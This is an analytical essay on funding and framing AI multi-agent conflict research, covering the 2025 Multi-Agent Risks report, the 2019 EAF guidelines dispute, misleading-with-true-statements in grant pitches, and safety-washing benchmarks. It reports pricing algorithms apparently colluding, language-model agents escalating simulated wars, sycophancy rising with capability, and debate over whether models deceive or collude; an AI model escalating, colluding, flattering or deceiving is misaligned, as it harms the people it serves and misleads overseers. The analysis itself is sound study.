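Near-term evidence plays a much larger part in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025 for people working on AI safety, governance and ethics. Its 44 authors include Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer, along with researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities. According to a note in the report, they do not all endorse every claim, and the views are not necessarily those of the foundation or its funders. Even so, the first item under the report's implications for governance is support for research on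 multi-agent risks, which the foundation funds.

Under the heading "real-world examples", Hammond and colleagues say they will ground each risk, wherever possible, in a real event, earlier research or a new experiment rather than in "merely hypothetical speculation". By this standard, a laboratory simulation counts as a real-world example. They label each of their 13 case studies by type and by the kind of failure it illustrates, so readers can count how many present harms they found. One kind of failure is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way.

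| Type of case study | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical example | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier research | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| New experiment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In two of the historical examples, software plausibly did harm by reacting to other software. These are the German petrol stations, listed under collusion, and the flash crash of 2010, listed under none of the three failures. The historical example of conflict is about "dead hands", systems meant to retaliate automatically after an attack. The other three conflict cases come from experiments with language models. In one, groups of models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the best model avoided collapse only 54% of the time. In another, agents ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral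 start. The third is about cooperation failing to evolve among agents.

The report by Hammond and colleagues contains no case of AI agents fighting each other and hurting anyone outside a simulation. Citing it as proof that AI conflict is already doing damage would be a misuse, though its title and its broad use of the word "conflict" make the mistake easy. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome among agents with partly different aims that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. This includes both war and overfishing. One of their near-term examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which they describe as very low-stakes. Such a wide definition makes present-day examples easy to find, but many of them don't involve threats or incompatible demands.

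In the report, Hammond and colleagues do give a reason to expect some present failures to persist. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and understanding each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they arise from what agents want rather than from limits on their abilities. In bargaining, for example, even a more capable agent that does not know how much the other side will accept must weigh a better deal against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes it will ask for too much.

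By this reasoning, one of the report's most striking results is among the least relevant to future conflict. The team trained one model on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move to the opposite side of the road. Together the two models failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. But the agents shared a goal, so this kind of failure should fade as AI improves. The models were also versions of GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025.

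Some of the examples do not fully support the claims based on them. For the German petrol market, Hammond and colleagues cite margin increases of 28% where two stations competed and 9% across all markets with competition, from a 2020 version of the study. They conclude that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The economists who did the study were more cautious because they could not inspect the software.

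Hammond and colleagues refer to the flash crash both when they argue that AI in military command could escalate a crisis faster than anyone intended and when they warn that pricing and trading agents could cause a catastrophe. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can react to each other too quickly for people to step in. It is very weak evidence about war, because armies may supervise their systems differently from traders, and a missile strike, unlike a trade, can't be cancelled afterwards.

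S-risks do not appear in the executive summary, the statement of scope or the chapters on miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Those parts discuss extortion and mention existential catastrophe as one end of the range of worries about AI. Hammond and colleagues explain that other writers have described possible catastrophes, and say they themselves prefer more concrete examples "at a more modest scale". They call the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda highly relevant but do not say why the centre wrote it.

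This is the closest any of these documents comes to the pattern that critics might suspect, but Hammond and colleagues do not pretend that their subject is present-day harm. They write that the effects will be most severe with more autonomous and powerful agents, and they concede that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare. A careful reader would understand that the main danger lay ahead, but would not learn from these chapters that some of the field's researchers and funders came to it out of concern about extreme suffering.

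The Cooperative AI Foundation also considers the future in its June 2026 funding call and in the advertisement for its 2027 doctoral fellowships. An applicant to either who offered only evidence about today's prices would misjudge what the foundation is looking for.

### The 2019 dispute over communication guidelines

The most serious complaint about openness in this field came from Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, which was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation and later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In an October 2019 essay, written while he was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, Knutsson (2019) accused the foundation and Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, of privately coordinating which ideas people should mention in public.

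One of the two documents he objected to was *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019), in which Vollmer, Torges and colleagues advised people who write about reducing suffering in the long-term future. They feared that a reader might try to cause human extinction after coming to believe that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should pursue only the best outcome, even against common-sense morality, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. They therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They also recommended that writers who did discuss such questions include some of the best arguments against their own position.

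Vollmer and colleagues also said that writers could circulate riskier texts privately among researchers instead of putting them online, and that the foundation had raised awareness of s-risks this way. They told writers to choose honesty wherever it conflicted with cooperation. The benefits they expected included preventing violence, joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, better recruits and more access to large donors.

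Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote the companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), for people whose main concern was human extinction. He asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still go very badly, for instance because of conflict involving advanced AI systems. He also encouraged them to discuss ways of reducing astronomical harms, but only with audiences that might be receptive. Open Philanthropy and other organisations endorsed the guidelines, which he did not intend for publication.

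Both documents were about pessimism over the long-term future. Neither contained advice to justify AI research by pointing to high prices, failing agents or any other near-term interaction harm. The closest advice is in the foundation's guidelines, where a sentence about near-term suffering in general suggests that writers may be more convincing if they say everyone agrees suffering is bad than if they refer to suffering-focused views. This replaces a contested reason with a popular one, but it isn't about AI. The dispute is therefore evidence about disclosure and trust, not about whether anyone used present harms to disguise a long-range purpose.

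Some of what Knutsson says is well documented. He quotes the guidelines at length, along with messages in which Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's two directors, described the guidelines as a coordinated effort. Torges accepted that the foundation would now promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but thought this worthwhile because more widely read authors would take its perspective into account. Knutsson leaves out the words "and s-risks" when he summarises the message at the start of his essay. Those words matter most for AI conflict research because they show that the foundation was willing to say less about its own central concern so that these authors would consider its views.

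Knutsson also reports that Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper discussed the argument that some moral theories would favour destroying the world. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press the point.

The claim about money is less certain. Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation a $1,000,000 grant in July 2019, the month Torges sent Knutsson both sets of guidelines, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson suspects that it was partly meant to silence pessimistic views. His evidence is the timing, Beckstead's two roles, and two conversations. From one, with a manager at the foundation, he gathered that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. In the other, someone told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them.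 He produces no document for either conversation, and he acknowledges that he does not have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay.

Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy by email whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and he published his emails in November 2019. By his account, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its public grant page. He also asked Torges, who first said that he could not share further information and then that the foundation did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue. Only Knutsson's summaries of these replies are public, because neither Torges nor Open Philanthropy answered his request to publish them.

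Open Philanthropy was more candid than Knutsson's exchanges might suggest about wanting to influence what its grantee emphasised. In its grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, the funder explains that it had felt ambivalent about the foundation's work because speculative work focused on suffering could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. A "major purpose" of the grant was to encourage the foundation, and others like it, to put more emphasis on objectives that people with different values share. The page does not mention the guidelines.

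The foundation gave its own account that December in *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*. It said it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead after years in which researchers worried about extinction and researchers worried about s-risks had hardly worked together. It expected the guidelines to reduce the risk of violence and increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The foundation thus connected the guidelines with the grant, but this does not establish that Open Philanthropy made them a condition. A funder may be more willing to support an organisation that has already changed in a way the funder likes, and the foundation had written its first draft in March, four months before the award. Knutsson's suspicion that the grant would not have come without the guidelines could be right, but nothing public confirms it.

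The foundation published both documents with the plan. It listed its handling of them among the year's mistakes, saying it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner. Publishing them was a change of policy, because the September version had still told recipients to ask Torges before sharing it.

Publishing the two documents made at least one critic less suspicious. In the comments under *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, a reader complained that the arrangement looked lopsided because people worried about extinction only had to mention outcomes they should already consider terrible, while people with suffering-focused views had to present arguments against their own ethics. A staff member pointed to the newly published texts and replied that writers were asked in both to represent their views honestly. The reader compared them and still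 found a difference in what each side was asked to do, but concluded that the arrangement might be fair.

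## How a true justification can still mislead

Both sets of guidelines in the 2019 dispute told writers to be honest, but a writer could have followed that advice and still left readers with a false belief. The same can happen in a grant application. Suppose a research group asks a government agency for $500,000 to study how AI agents make commitments they cannot take back. The group wants to stop future AI systems from carrying out terrible threats. Its application opens with the figures on pricing software and margins at German petrol stations, then describes the planned experiments. Every sentence is true, but an official reading it may expect the project to make petrol cheaper.

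### What naming a harm implies

The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature. On his account, listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful by saying enough, having evidence for it, staying relevant and speaking clearly. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for an unstated belief that would explain it. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writing a reference for a student seeking a philosophy post says only that the student's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because a teacher with something better to say would have said it.

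The official reads the petrol figures in the same way. An application has limited space and is supposed to show what the money will achieve, so she assumes the project will reduce the harm described on the first page. She also assumes this harm is the group's main reason for the work, since applicants with a more important reason would normally give it. The second assumption is false, even if the project turns out to affect prices.

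A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The group could add that it does not expect to lower petrol prices and mentions them only as an example of software interacting in ways nobody planned. It would lose only the support of readers who had misunderstood. If its members are reluctant to add this, the justification probably persuades people partly because they misunderstand it.

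How much a sentence implies depends on where it appears. Readers of academic papers are used to introductions that start with a vivid example, such as high fuel prices, and few would expect a theorem about commitment to lower those prices. In an application to an agency that pays for public benefits, the same opening more strongly implies that the research will help lower them.

### Misleading with true statements

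An applicant is paltering if they foresee the false inference and want the official to draw it. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It distinguishes this from lying outright and from lying by omission, which is leaving someone else's mistake uncorrected.

In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth most as a commercial development, which was what the buyer planned. When the sellers asked about this, some buyers told the truth and others lied. The rest replied that they had only developed residential property before, which was true but misleading. Of the sellers who heard that reply, 8% believed the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 92% who heard the truth and 3% who heard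 the lie. On average, the sellers would accept $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the misleading reply and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

People seem to find it easier to justify misleading someone with a true statement, known as paltering, than lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling an unreliable used car to a buyer who wanted to know whether it had ever had problems. Some could either admit the problems or deny them. Others could either admit them or say, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Of those who could mislead with the truth, 71% did so, while 55% of those who could lie did. This was despite the lie offering an 80% chance of a bonus and the misleading truth only 60%.

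People who palter also judge it to be more honest than their targets do. In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated online over a similar piece of land. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers, once they learned what the buyers had known, rated it at 2.8. The group's feeling that it has been honest is therefore weak evidence that the official would agree.

A further 255 participants imagined misleading a buyer about a car's engine, and they judged themselves less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine directly. Funders usually ask directly on their forms who will benefit from a project and how. An applicant who answers by citing petrol prices is in much the same position as a seller who has been asked about the engine.

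Other researchers later accused Francesca Gino, one of this paper's five authors, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' page on this paper, *Living #49*, contains her co-authors' statements about who handled the data. Three of the four say she helped collect data only for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth does not know. None of the results above comes from that survey.

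A bigger limitation is that these participants were haggling with strangers whose interests opposed theirs, and the palterers knew the truth. The research group's members may sincerely believe that their work will eventually make pricing agents behave better. If so, they are not paltering, and they would mislead the official only if that belief is wrong.

### One phrase for two dangers

Equivocation is using a word or phrase in two different senses within one argument. The group might argue that multi-agent risks already cost drivers money, that its project reduces multi-agent risks, and that it therefore addresses something that costs drivers money. Both premises may be true. But "multi-agent risks" means high prices in the first premise and threats between powerful AI systems in the second, so the conclusion does not follow.

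The field's vocabulary makes this easy to do by accident, since "conflict" and "collusion" each cover very different problems. Broad terms are useful when several problems share a cause, because a discovery about that cause would help with all of them. But someone has to show that the cause is shared, and cartels and failed negotiations are poor candidates.

Two commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, disagreed about why people in AI safety so often blur present harms with catastrophe. One thought that people worried about existential risk do it deliberately, to gain political capital with the left. This commenter gave several examples without links, including an introductory course that listed about a dozen other AI issues before AI takeover, and safety staff at OpenAI who gained influence inside the company by blurring protecting its brand with preventing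 catastrophe. None of the examples involved AI conflict research.

The other commenter agreed that some of this happens but offered a less sinister explanation. Researchers who care about a long-term harm cannot test it directly, so they study something similar in a toy environment or a small model and present the experiment as work on the long-term harm. Psychologists do much the same when they test 20 undergraduates to understand the mind.

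That explanation fits much AI conflict research, including the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments with simple games. However, it explains why researchers describe a small study of present systems as work on a distant catastrophe, not why a group with a distant aim would open its application with petrol prices. A wish for political or financial support explains that better, although the group may simply be answering a form that asks about present benefits. The main documents of AI conflict research are mostly about future systems, so they give little support to the charge of deliberate equivocation in this field.

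More precise names would help. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Critch recommends "AI x-risk" in place of "long-term AI risk", or "large scale risk" for audiences who do not know that "x-risk" means existential risk. These terms describe the size of the danger. Funders of AI conflict research would also need to know whether a project studies agents that cooperate at other people's expense or agents that fail to cooperate at all.

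### Retreating to a safer claim

Suppose an economist on the agency's panel doubts that laboratory experiments will prevent a catastrophic war between AI systems. The group replies that it claims only that interactions between AI systems can go wrong, as the petrol stations show. The economist cannot deny this and drops the objection. The group still asks for $500,000, and a month later it tells its private donors that the project will help prevent catastrophic war. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose occupants lived in an open courtyard, the bailey, and withdrew to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked.

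Researchers often narrow their claims under criticism, which is honest if they then keep to the narrower claim. But their funding request should change too. If the group can defend only the claim that interacting programs can go wrong, it is asking for $500,000 to establish something two Amazon booksellers accidentally demonstrated in 2011.

A group that gives two reasons for its project can switch to one whenever the other is challenged. When the panel asks whether stricter competition enforcement would lower prices more cheaply, the group can reply that the project's real value is in preventing catastrophe. When the panel asks for evidence about catastrophe, the group can go back to talking about lower prices. If the group keeps switching, the panel never weighs either benefit against the cost.

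Adding the two benefits together is legitimate. If a project costs 10 units, and its effect on prices is worth 4 and its effect on catastrophic risk is worth 7, it is worth funding even though neither benefit would justify it alone. But the applicant then has to defend both figures. If the panel finds either figure too high by 2, the project is no longer worth its cost.

### When the same project is best for everything

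Some claims deserve suspicion before anyone checks the details. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. This would be a remarkable coincidence, so Eleanor may reasonably suspect that Oliver likes opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

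The best option for one goal is unlikely to also be the best for another, even when the goals are related. Lewis points out that people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Chance matters too, because many other options are usually nearly as good for the first goal, and one of them will probably be better for the second.

The probability that one option scores highest on both goals depends on the number of options. If there are only two, and their scores on the two goals follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. With a correlation of 0.5, this is two in three. The probability falls towards zero as the number of options grows, even if the correlation stays at 0.5, and funders often choose among hundreds of proposals.

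A weaker claim, that a project is good for both goals, is much easier to believe. The invented scores below show the difference.

| Project | Lowering prices | Preventing catastrophic conflict | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that detects collusion | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Experiments on commitment by pricing agents | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Theory of threats between advanced AIs | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An official who cares only about prices should fund the detection software, and a donor who cares only about catastrophe should fund the theory. The experiments are the best choice for someone who weights both goals equally, though they are not the best way to achieve either.

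Clifton chose the topics of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda partly for their value to people with priorities other than s-risks. He was looking for overlap, so it is not very surprising that he found some. For the same reason, one would not expect his topics to be the best available for people who do not share his concern.

Rohin Shah came to a similar view of the agenda in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research that he edited. He thought focusing on this work made sense under a suffering-focused ethics in which s-risks far outweigh existential risks. An AI system indifferent to people would have little reason to make them suffer, so he considered conflict and carried-out threats the most plausible routes to an s-risk. On other ethical views, he expected other technical safety research to have more impact because it could more directly target AI systems that do not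 care about people. He thought that danger was more likely and easier to reduce by technical means.

A second reviewer in the newsletter was more enthusiastic and thought the work on cooperation was useful under most value systems. This is compatible with Shah's opinion, since work can be useful without being the best use of a researcher's time. One reader objected that parts of the agenda also matter for ordinary alignment research, such as the question of when people come to believe an AI's commitments. Shah then rewrote his opinion to clarify that he did not consider the agenda useless for everything except s-risks. He added that it might be quite important for strategy research, but still did not recommend those parts to people with other priorities. In a later issue, he listed avoiding conflict and bargaining failures among the ways that research on cooperative AI could reduce existential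 risk.

In its 2021 overview, *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, the Center on Long-Term Risk supports its claim to broad appeal by pointing to two research agendas motivated by concerns other than s-risks. This is reasonable evidence that the topic is valuable, because people with different concerns arrived at it. But Shah had doubted that the centre's agenda was the best choice for people worried about extinction. Petrol prices have much less to do with s-risks than extinction does, so a group would need very good evidence to call its work on threats the best way to help drivers.

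### Is the short-term pitch dishonest?

The charge of dishonesty came up explicitly in an EA Forum debate about existential risk. The essayist Scott Alexander had argued that campaigners could appeal to people without mentioning the moral importance of future generations, because an existential catastrophe would also "kill them and everyone they know". Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, doubted that the short-term case was strong enough by itself.

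Lifland tested this with rough estimates that counted only people alive now. He assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that costs $375 per life saved. He estimated $450 for animal welfare work, converted into human lives, and $4,500 for global health charities. Because such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, he concluded that the three were roughly comparable. Someone who did not care about future people would therefore have no clear reason to prioritise existential risk. A commenter on the post pointed out that the estimates for existential risk were too favourable, since people alive now will age and die over the century in which the catastrophe might happen.

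Alexander defended his approach in the comments, and Lifland replied that such a pitch "feels intellectually dishonest to some extent" to him. He objected that the pitch relies on short-term and long-term thinking leading to the same conclusion, and he thought it very unclear that they do. He thought it would be less dishonest for campaigners to say that much of their concern comes from extinction being bad beyond the deaths themselves.

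The problem is worse for AI conflict research. Extinction would kill people alive today, so the short-term and long-term arguments in that debate are at least about the same event. This is often not true of work on s-risks. Lifland quotes a forum user, antimonyanthony, who says that for people focused on preventing the worst outcomes "there simply isn't this convenient convergence". High petrol margins and a carried-out threat, for example, are different events with different victims. The exception is a war between AI systems that might kill everyone within a few decades, which people could want to prevent to save their own lives.

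Lifland also thought honesty in a pitch matters most with people who might work on the problem themselves, because they need coherent reasons for what they do. He was less sure about donors, and even less about policymakers. For AI conflict research, there is a good argument for reversing that order, because new researchers and specialist donors will soon hear about s-risks from their colleagues, while an official who receives one application about petrol prices may never hear about them.

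### Judging the work instead of the motive

One defence of the group is that funders should judge a project on its merits. If its experiments are sound and useful, everyone can use the results, whatever fears motivated the researchers. Scientists also work for fame, promotion or the pleasure of solving a puzzle, and nobody expects them to list these motives in an application. A duty to disclose motives could hurt people with unusual ethical views whose work is as good as anyone else's. Lewis is suspicious of Oliver but accepts that a biased person can be right and that bias alone does not make an argument unsound.

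This defence works for anything the panel can check itself, such as a proof, a piece of code or a finished experiment. It also covers the ethical views behind a project, since an official can assess an experiment about commitment without knowing whether the researcher believes that extreme suffering outweighs happiness.

The defence is weaker when the panel has to rely on the applicants' judgement. A grant proposal is mostly prediction, and the applicants choose which evidence to present. Lewis compares this to hearing the case for God's existence from a Christian apologist. A listener should somewhat discount even a convincing-sounding case, because the apologist has probably selected the evidence that favours it.

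Motives also help predict what researchers will do after they receive the money. Suppose the group finds, halfway through the project, one technique that makes threats less damaging and another that lowers prices, and can afford to develop only one. It will probably choose the technique for threats. The panel may have judged the original plan fairly without foreseeing this choice.

In any case, the official's mistake in the original example was about the project's effect, which she expected to be cheaper petrol. A funder who judges only on merit needs to know what a project is likely to achieve, so this defence cannot excuse an application that misleads her about that.

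### Agreeing on the project for different reasons

People often support the same policy for different reasons, and little would get done in politics if they had to settle their philosophical differences first. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend that people concerned about AI make more use of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized agreements", in which the parties settle on a practical step without agreeing on the principles behind it. Stix and Maas consider these most suitable when action is urgent and agreement on principles does not seem close.

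AI conflict research looks like something people could support for different reasons. A competition authority, a company that fears other firms' agents will cheat its own, and a donor concerned about s-risks might all want a public test environment in which agents from different developers negotiate. They wouldn't have to agree on the moral importance of the far future, which they could debate for decades while AI agents spread through the economy.

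Stix and Maas call such an agreement a stopgap and warn that it might suddenly break down when new questions arise. If its wording is sloppy, the parties may not have agreed on any particular policy and may only be adding another broad statement of AI principles to the many that have little effect. They also acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which a critic could dispute.

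An agreement to "support research on multi-agent risk" would be sloppy in this way, because the competition authority and the donor could both sign it while wanting very different research. An agreement to build the test environment and publish how often agents from different developers fail to reach a deal would be much more specific. It could still break down if the tests showed that the agents best at keeping agreements were also best at keeping prices high. The donor might then want developers to copy those agents, while the authority might want to ban them. Discussing this possibility at the start would leave both better prepared.

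None of this defends the group's appeal to petrol prices. The official's reason for supporting the project does differ from the group's, but it is false, and she got it from the group's application. The parties to an incompletely theorized agreement don't have to disclose their ethical theories, but each of them needs an accurate understanding of what they are agreeing to do.

### Choosing reasons the listener accepts

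A doctor who is worried about a patient's lungs may talk about the price of cigarettes. The patient really will save money by quitting and can decide to quit for that reason alone. Most people would call this tactful, because the doctor appeals to something the patient cares about. Speakers who give only their own deepest reasons will mostly persuade people who already agree with them.

Alexander similarly defended the short-term pitch by arguing that ordinary people would choose between preventing the deaths of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages without consulting cost-effectiveness estimates. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a political version of the argument. It suggests that voters' worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance may be the "gateway" that gets existential risk onto the agenda, and that these worries are connected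 to the fear of losing control of AI.

This defence works if the reason would still be good enough for listeners who knew what the speaker knows. The doctor's argument meets that condition, because the patient saves the same amount of money even after learning that the doctor was thinking about cancer. But the group's argument would not be good enough for an official whose job is to lower prices, because according to the scores in the table, she would do better to fund the detection software.

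The group might have a good near-term reason to give a different official, one whose job is to find out how AI agents behave in markets before more companies use them. The experiments could provide that knowledge even if they didn't lower petrol prices. The group could leave petrol prices out and offer this official a present benefit it expects to deliver.

A gateway argument should also lead people to the larger concern. An official who comes to a meeting about pricing software and hears about catastrophic threats the same afternoon has been introduced to the subject, but if she first reads about them in a newspaper two years after awarding the grant, she has reason to feel used. A participant in the discussion of Lifland's post suggested opening with the danger that might come soon and bringing in the longtermist reason a few steps later. The group could put that reason in the second paragraph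 of its application, so that the official would read it before deciding on the grant.

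## Comparison with safety-washing and with the dispute over present harms

Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to AI safety when it contributes little or nothing to it. An official who first learned of the group's real concern from a newspaper might accuse the group of this. The accusation would be slightly inaccurate, because research on threats between AI systems may contribute a great deal to safety, though not to the kind the official thought she was paying for. But people have examined safety-washing more closely than dual justification, and comparing the two helps to show who is harmed when research is mislabeled.

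### Companies that advertise safety

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing". *Beware safety-washing*, an EA Forum essay, gives the example of hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. An AI company can do something similar by working on whichever safety problem suits it, or by featuring its safety team in publicity while giving the team little power. According to the essay, people then lose track of what "safety" means, some go to work for companies they would otherwise avoid, and the public worries less than it should. The company also has less reason to make its products safer, because it already gets credit for safety.

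Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives a fairly clear case, drawn from the records of the Midas Project, a campaign group. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents.

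Other cases are harder to classify. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios adds that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Anthropic had dropped its commitment in February. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained publicly that the commitment had put the company under great pressure to declare its models harmless. A critic could consider dropping the commitment a bad decision without believing that Anthropic had misled anyone.

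The law firm Cooley, in *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), warns that AI companies may be liable if the safety disclosures they now make to regulators and consumers differ from what they tell investors. Those state laws concern AI companies, not grant applicants, but a group that talks about petrol prices to an agency and catastrophic war to its donors is also relying on neither audience learning what it told the other.

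People in AI safety disagree about whether safety-washing has to be deliberate. Some treat the word as a personal attack and think it simpler to assume that researchers whose work does not help have made a mistake. Others reply that people who greenwash are seldom scheming, and that a tobacco company's statisticians may sincerely believe in research that their employer's interests have skewed. If this second view is right, the group's sincerity would not be enough to clear it of safety-washing.

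A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* argued that the term could become a "bludgeon" against people who favour a different approach to AI safety, because nobody knows the correct approach, whereas anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions. The commenter imagined a researcher who finds the arguments for extinction risk flimsy and works on faulty medical diagnoses instead. That researcher could still be accused of safety-washing, despite making AI safer in the ordinary sense.

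The risk of this has probably grown, because a small circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes. The commenter liked the essay's suggestion to say "existential safety" when that is the intended meaning. AI conflict researchers would need a further distinction, because an s-risk can occur without extinction.

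### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the term "safetywashing" a second meaning, which is misrepresenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. They also proposed a way to measure how easily a benchmark, or standard test, allows this.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they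 are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Several safety benchmarks correlated even more strongly with capability, including ETHICS (0.82), which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, TruthfulQA (0.81), which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions, and MT-Bench (0.79), which measures how well its answers suit people's preferences. A company could improve its scores on all three by training a larger model. Some tests of bias had low correlations with capability, and other safety benchmarks had negative ones, meaning that more capable models flattered users more (−0.67) and had more knowledge relevant to biological weapons (−0.88). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

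Their best illustration concerns calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. A company that released a more accurate model could therefore present a better Brier score as evidence of better calibration, even if calibration had not improved.

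A safety property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be important, but Ren and colleagues infer that larger models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. A benchmark with a low correlation may still measure nothing useful. Ren and colleagues also name grant applications as a cause of safety-washing, because researchers who mainly advance capabilities have a reason to describe their work as safety when funders want safety work.

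The models in that study are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, so they would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the smaller sample.

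They also showed that a program can get a respectable R-Judge score without any judgement. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). With 52.7% of the records unsafe, that comes to 0.69, which beat five of the 21 real models. On AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, a model can look safe because it fails at harmful tasks. AgentHarm records how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and it does not distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm result of 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless.

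Greater capability can make a model more or less safe. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely, though capability alone did not ensure safe behavior. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon.

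AI conflict researchers could use the same check on their own work. Suppose the group builds a benchmark that measures how often agents from different developers reach agreement. If scores closely track capability, ordinary progress may solve much of the problem, as Hammond and colleagues expect for agents that share a goal. If more capable agents fail just as often, or make more threats, the group has a better case for its $500,000. It should also check whether agents that never carry out a threat are just too weak to do so.

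### When product safety borrows the language of catastrophe

In early 2026, critics within AI safety described a practice that is almost the reverse of the group's. They accept that superintelligent AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but argue that researchers who start from this fear often end up testing and monitoring today's models, work that AI companies would have to do anyway to sell those models. The critics say these researchers still describe the work as a defence against catastrophe, and donors still fund it.

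The critics compare this to philanthropists who worry about rogue self-driving cars and pay researchers to make current cars safer. The work is useful, but the manufacturers already have a commercial reason to do it, and it may mainly lead people to adopt the cars sooner. The critics advise researchers to be honest with funders and themselves about which problem they are working on.

The critics also objected to how researchers interpret experiments. Researchers may describe a model that seems to act deceptively as pursuing its own goals, when it may only have failed to do what its developers wanted. The critics said that current models lacked the prerequisites for colluding with each other or carrying out long deceptive plans, since they could not even stay consistent when someone slightly reworded a prompt. In their view, a model that acts out a dangerous scenario shows only that it can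 reason about the scenario it was given.

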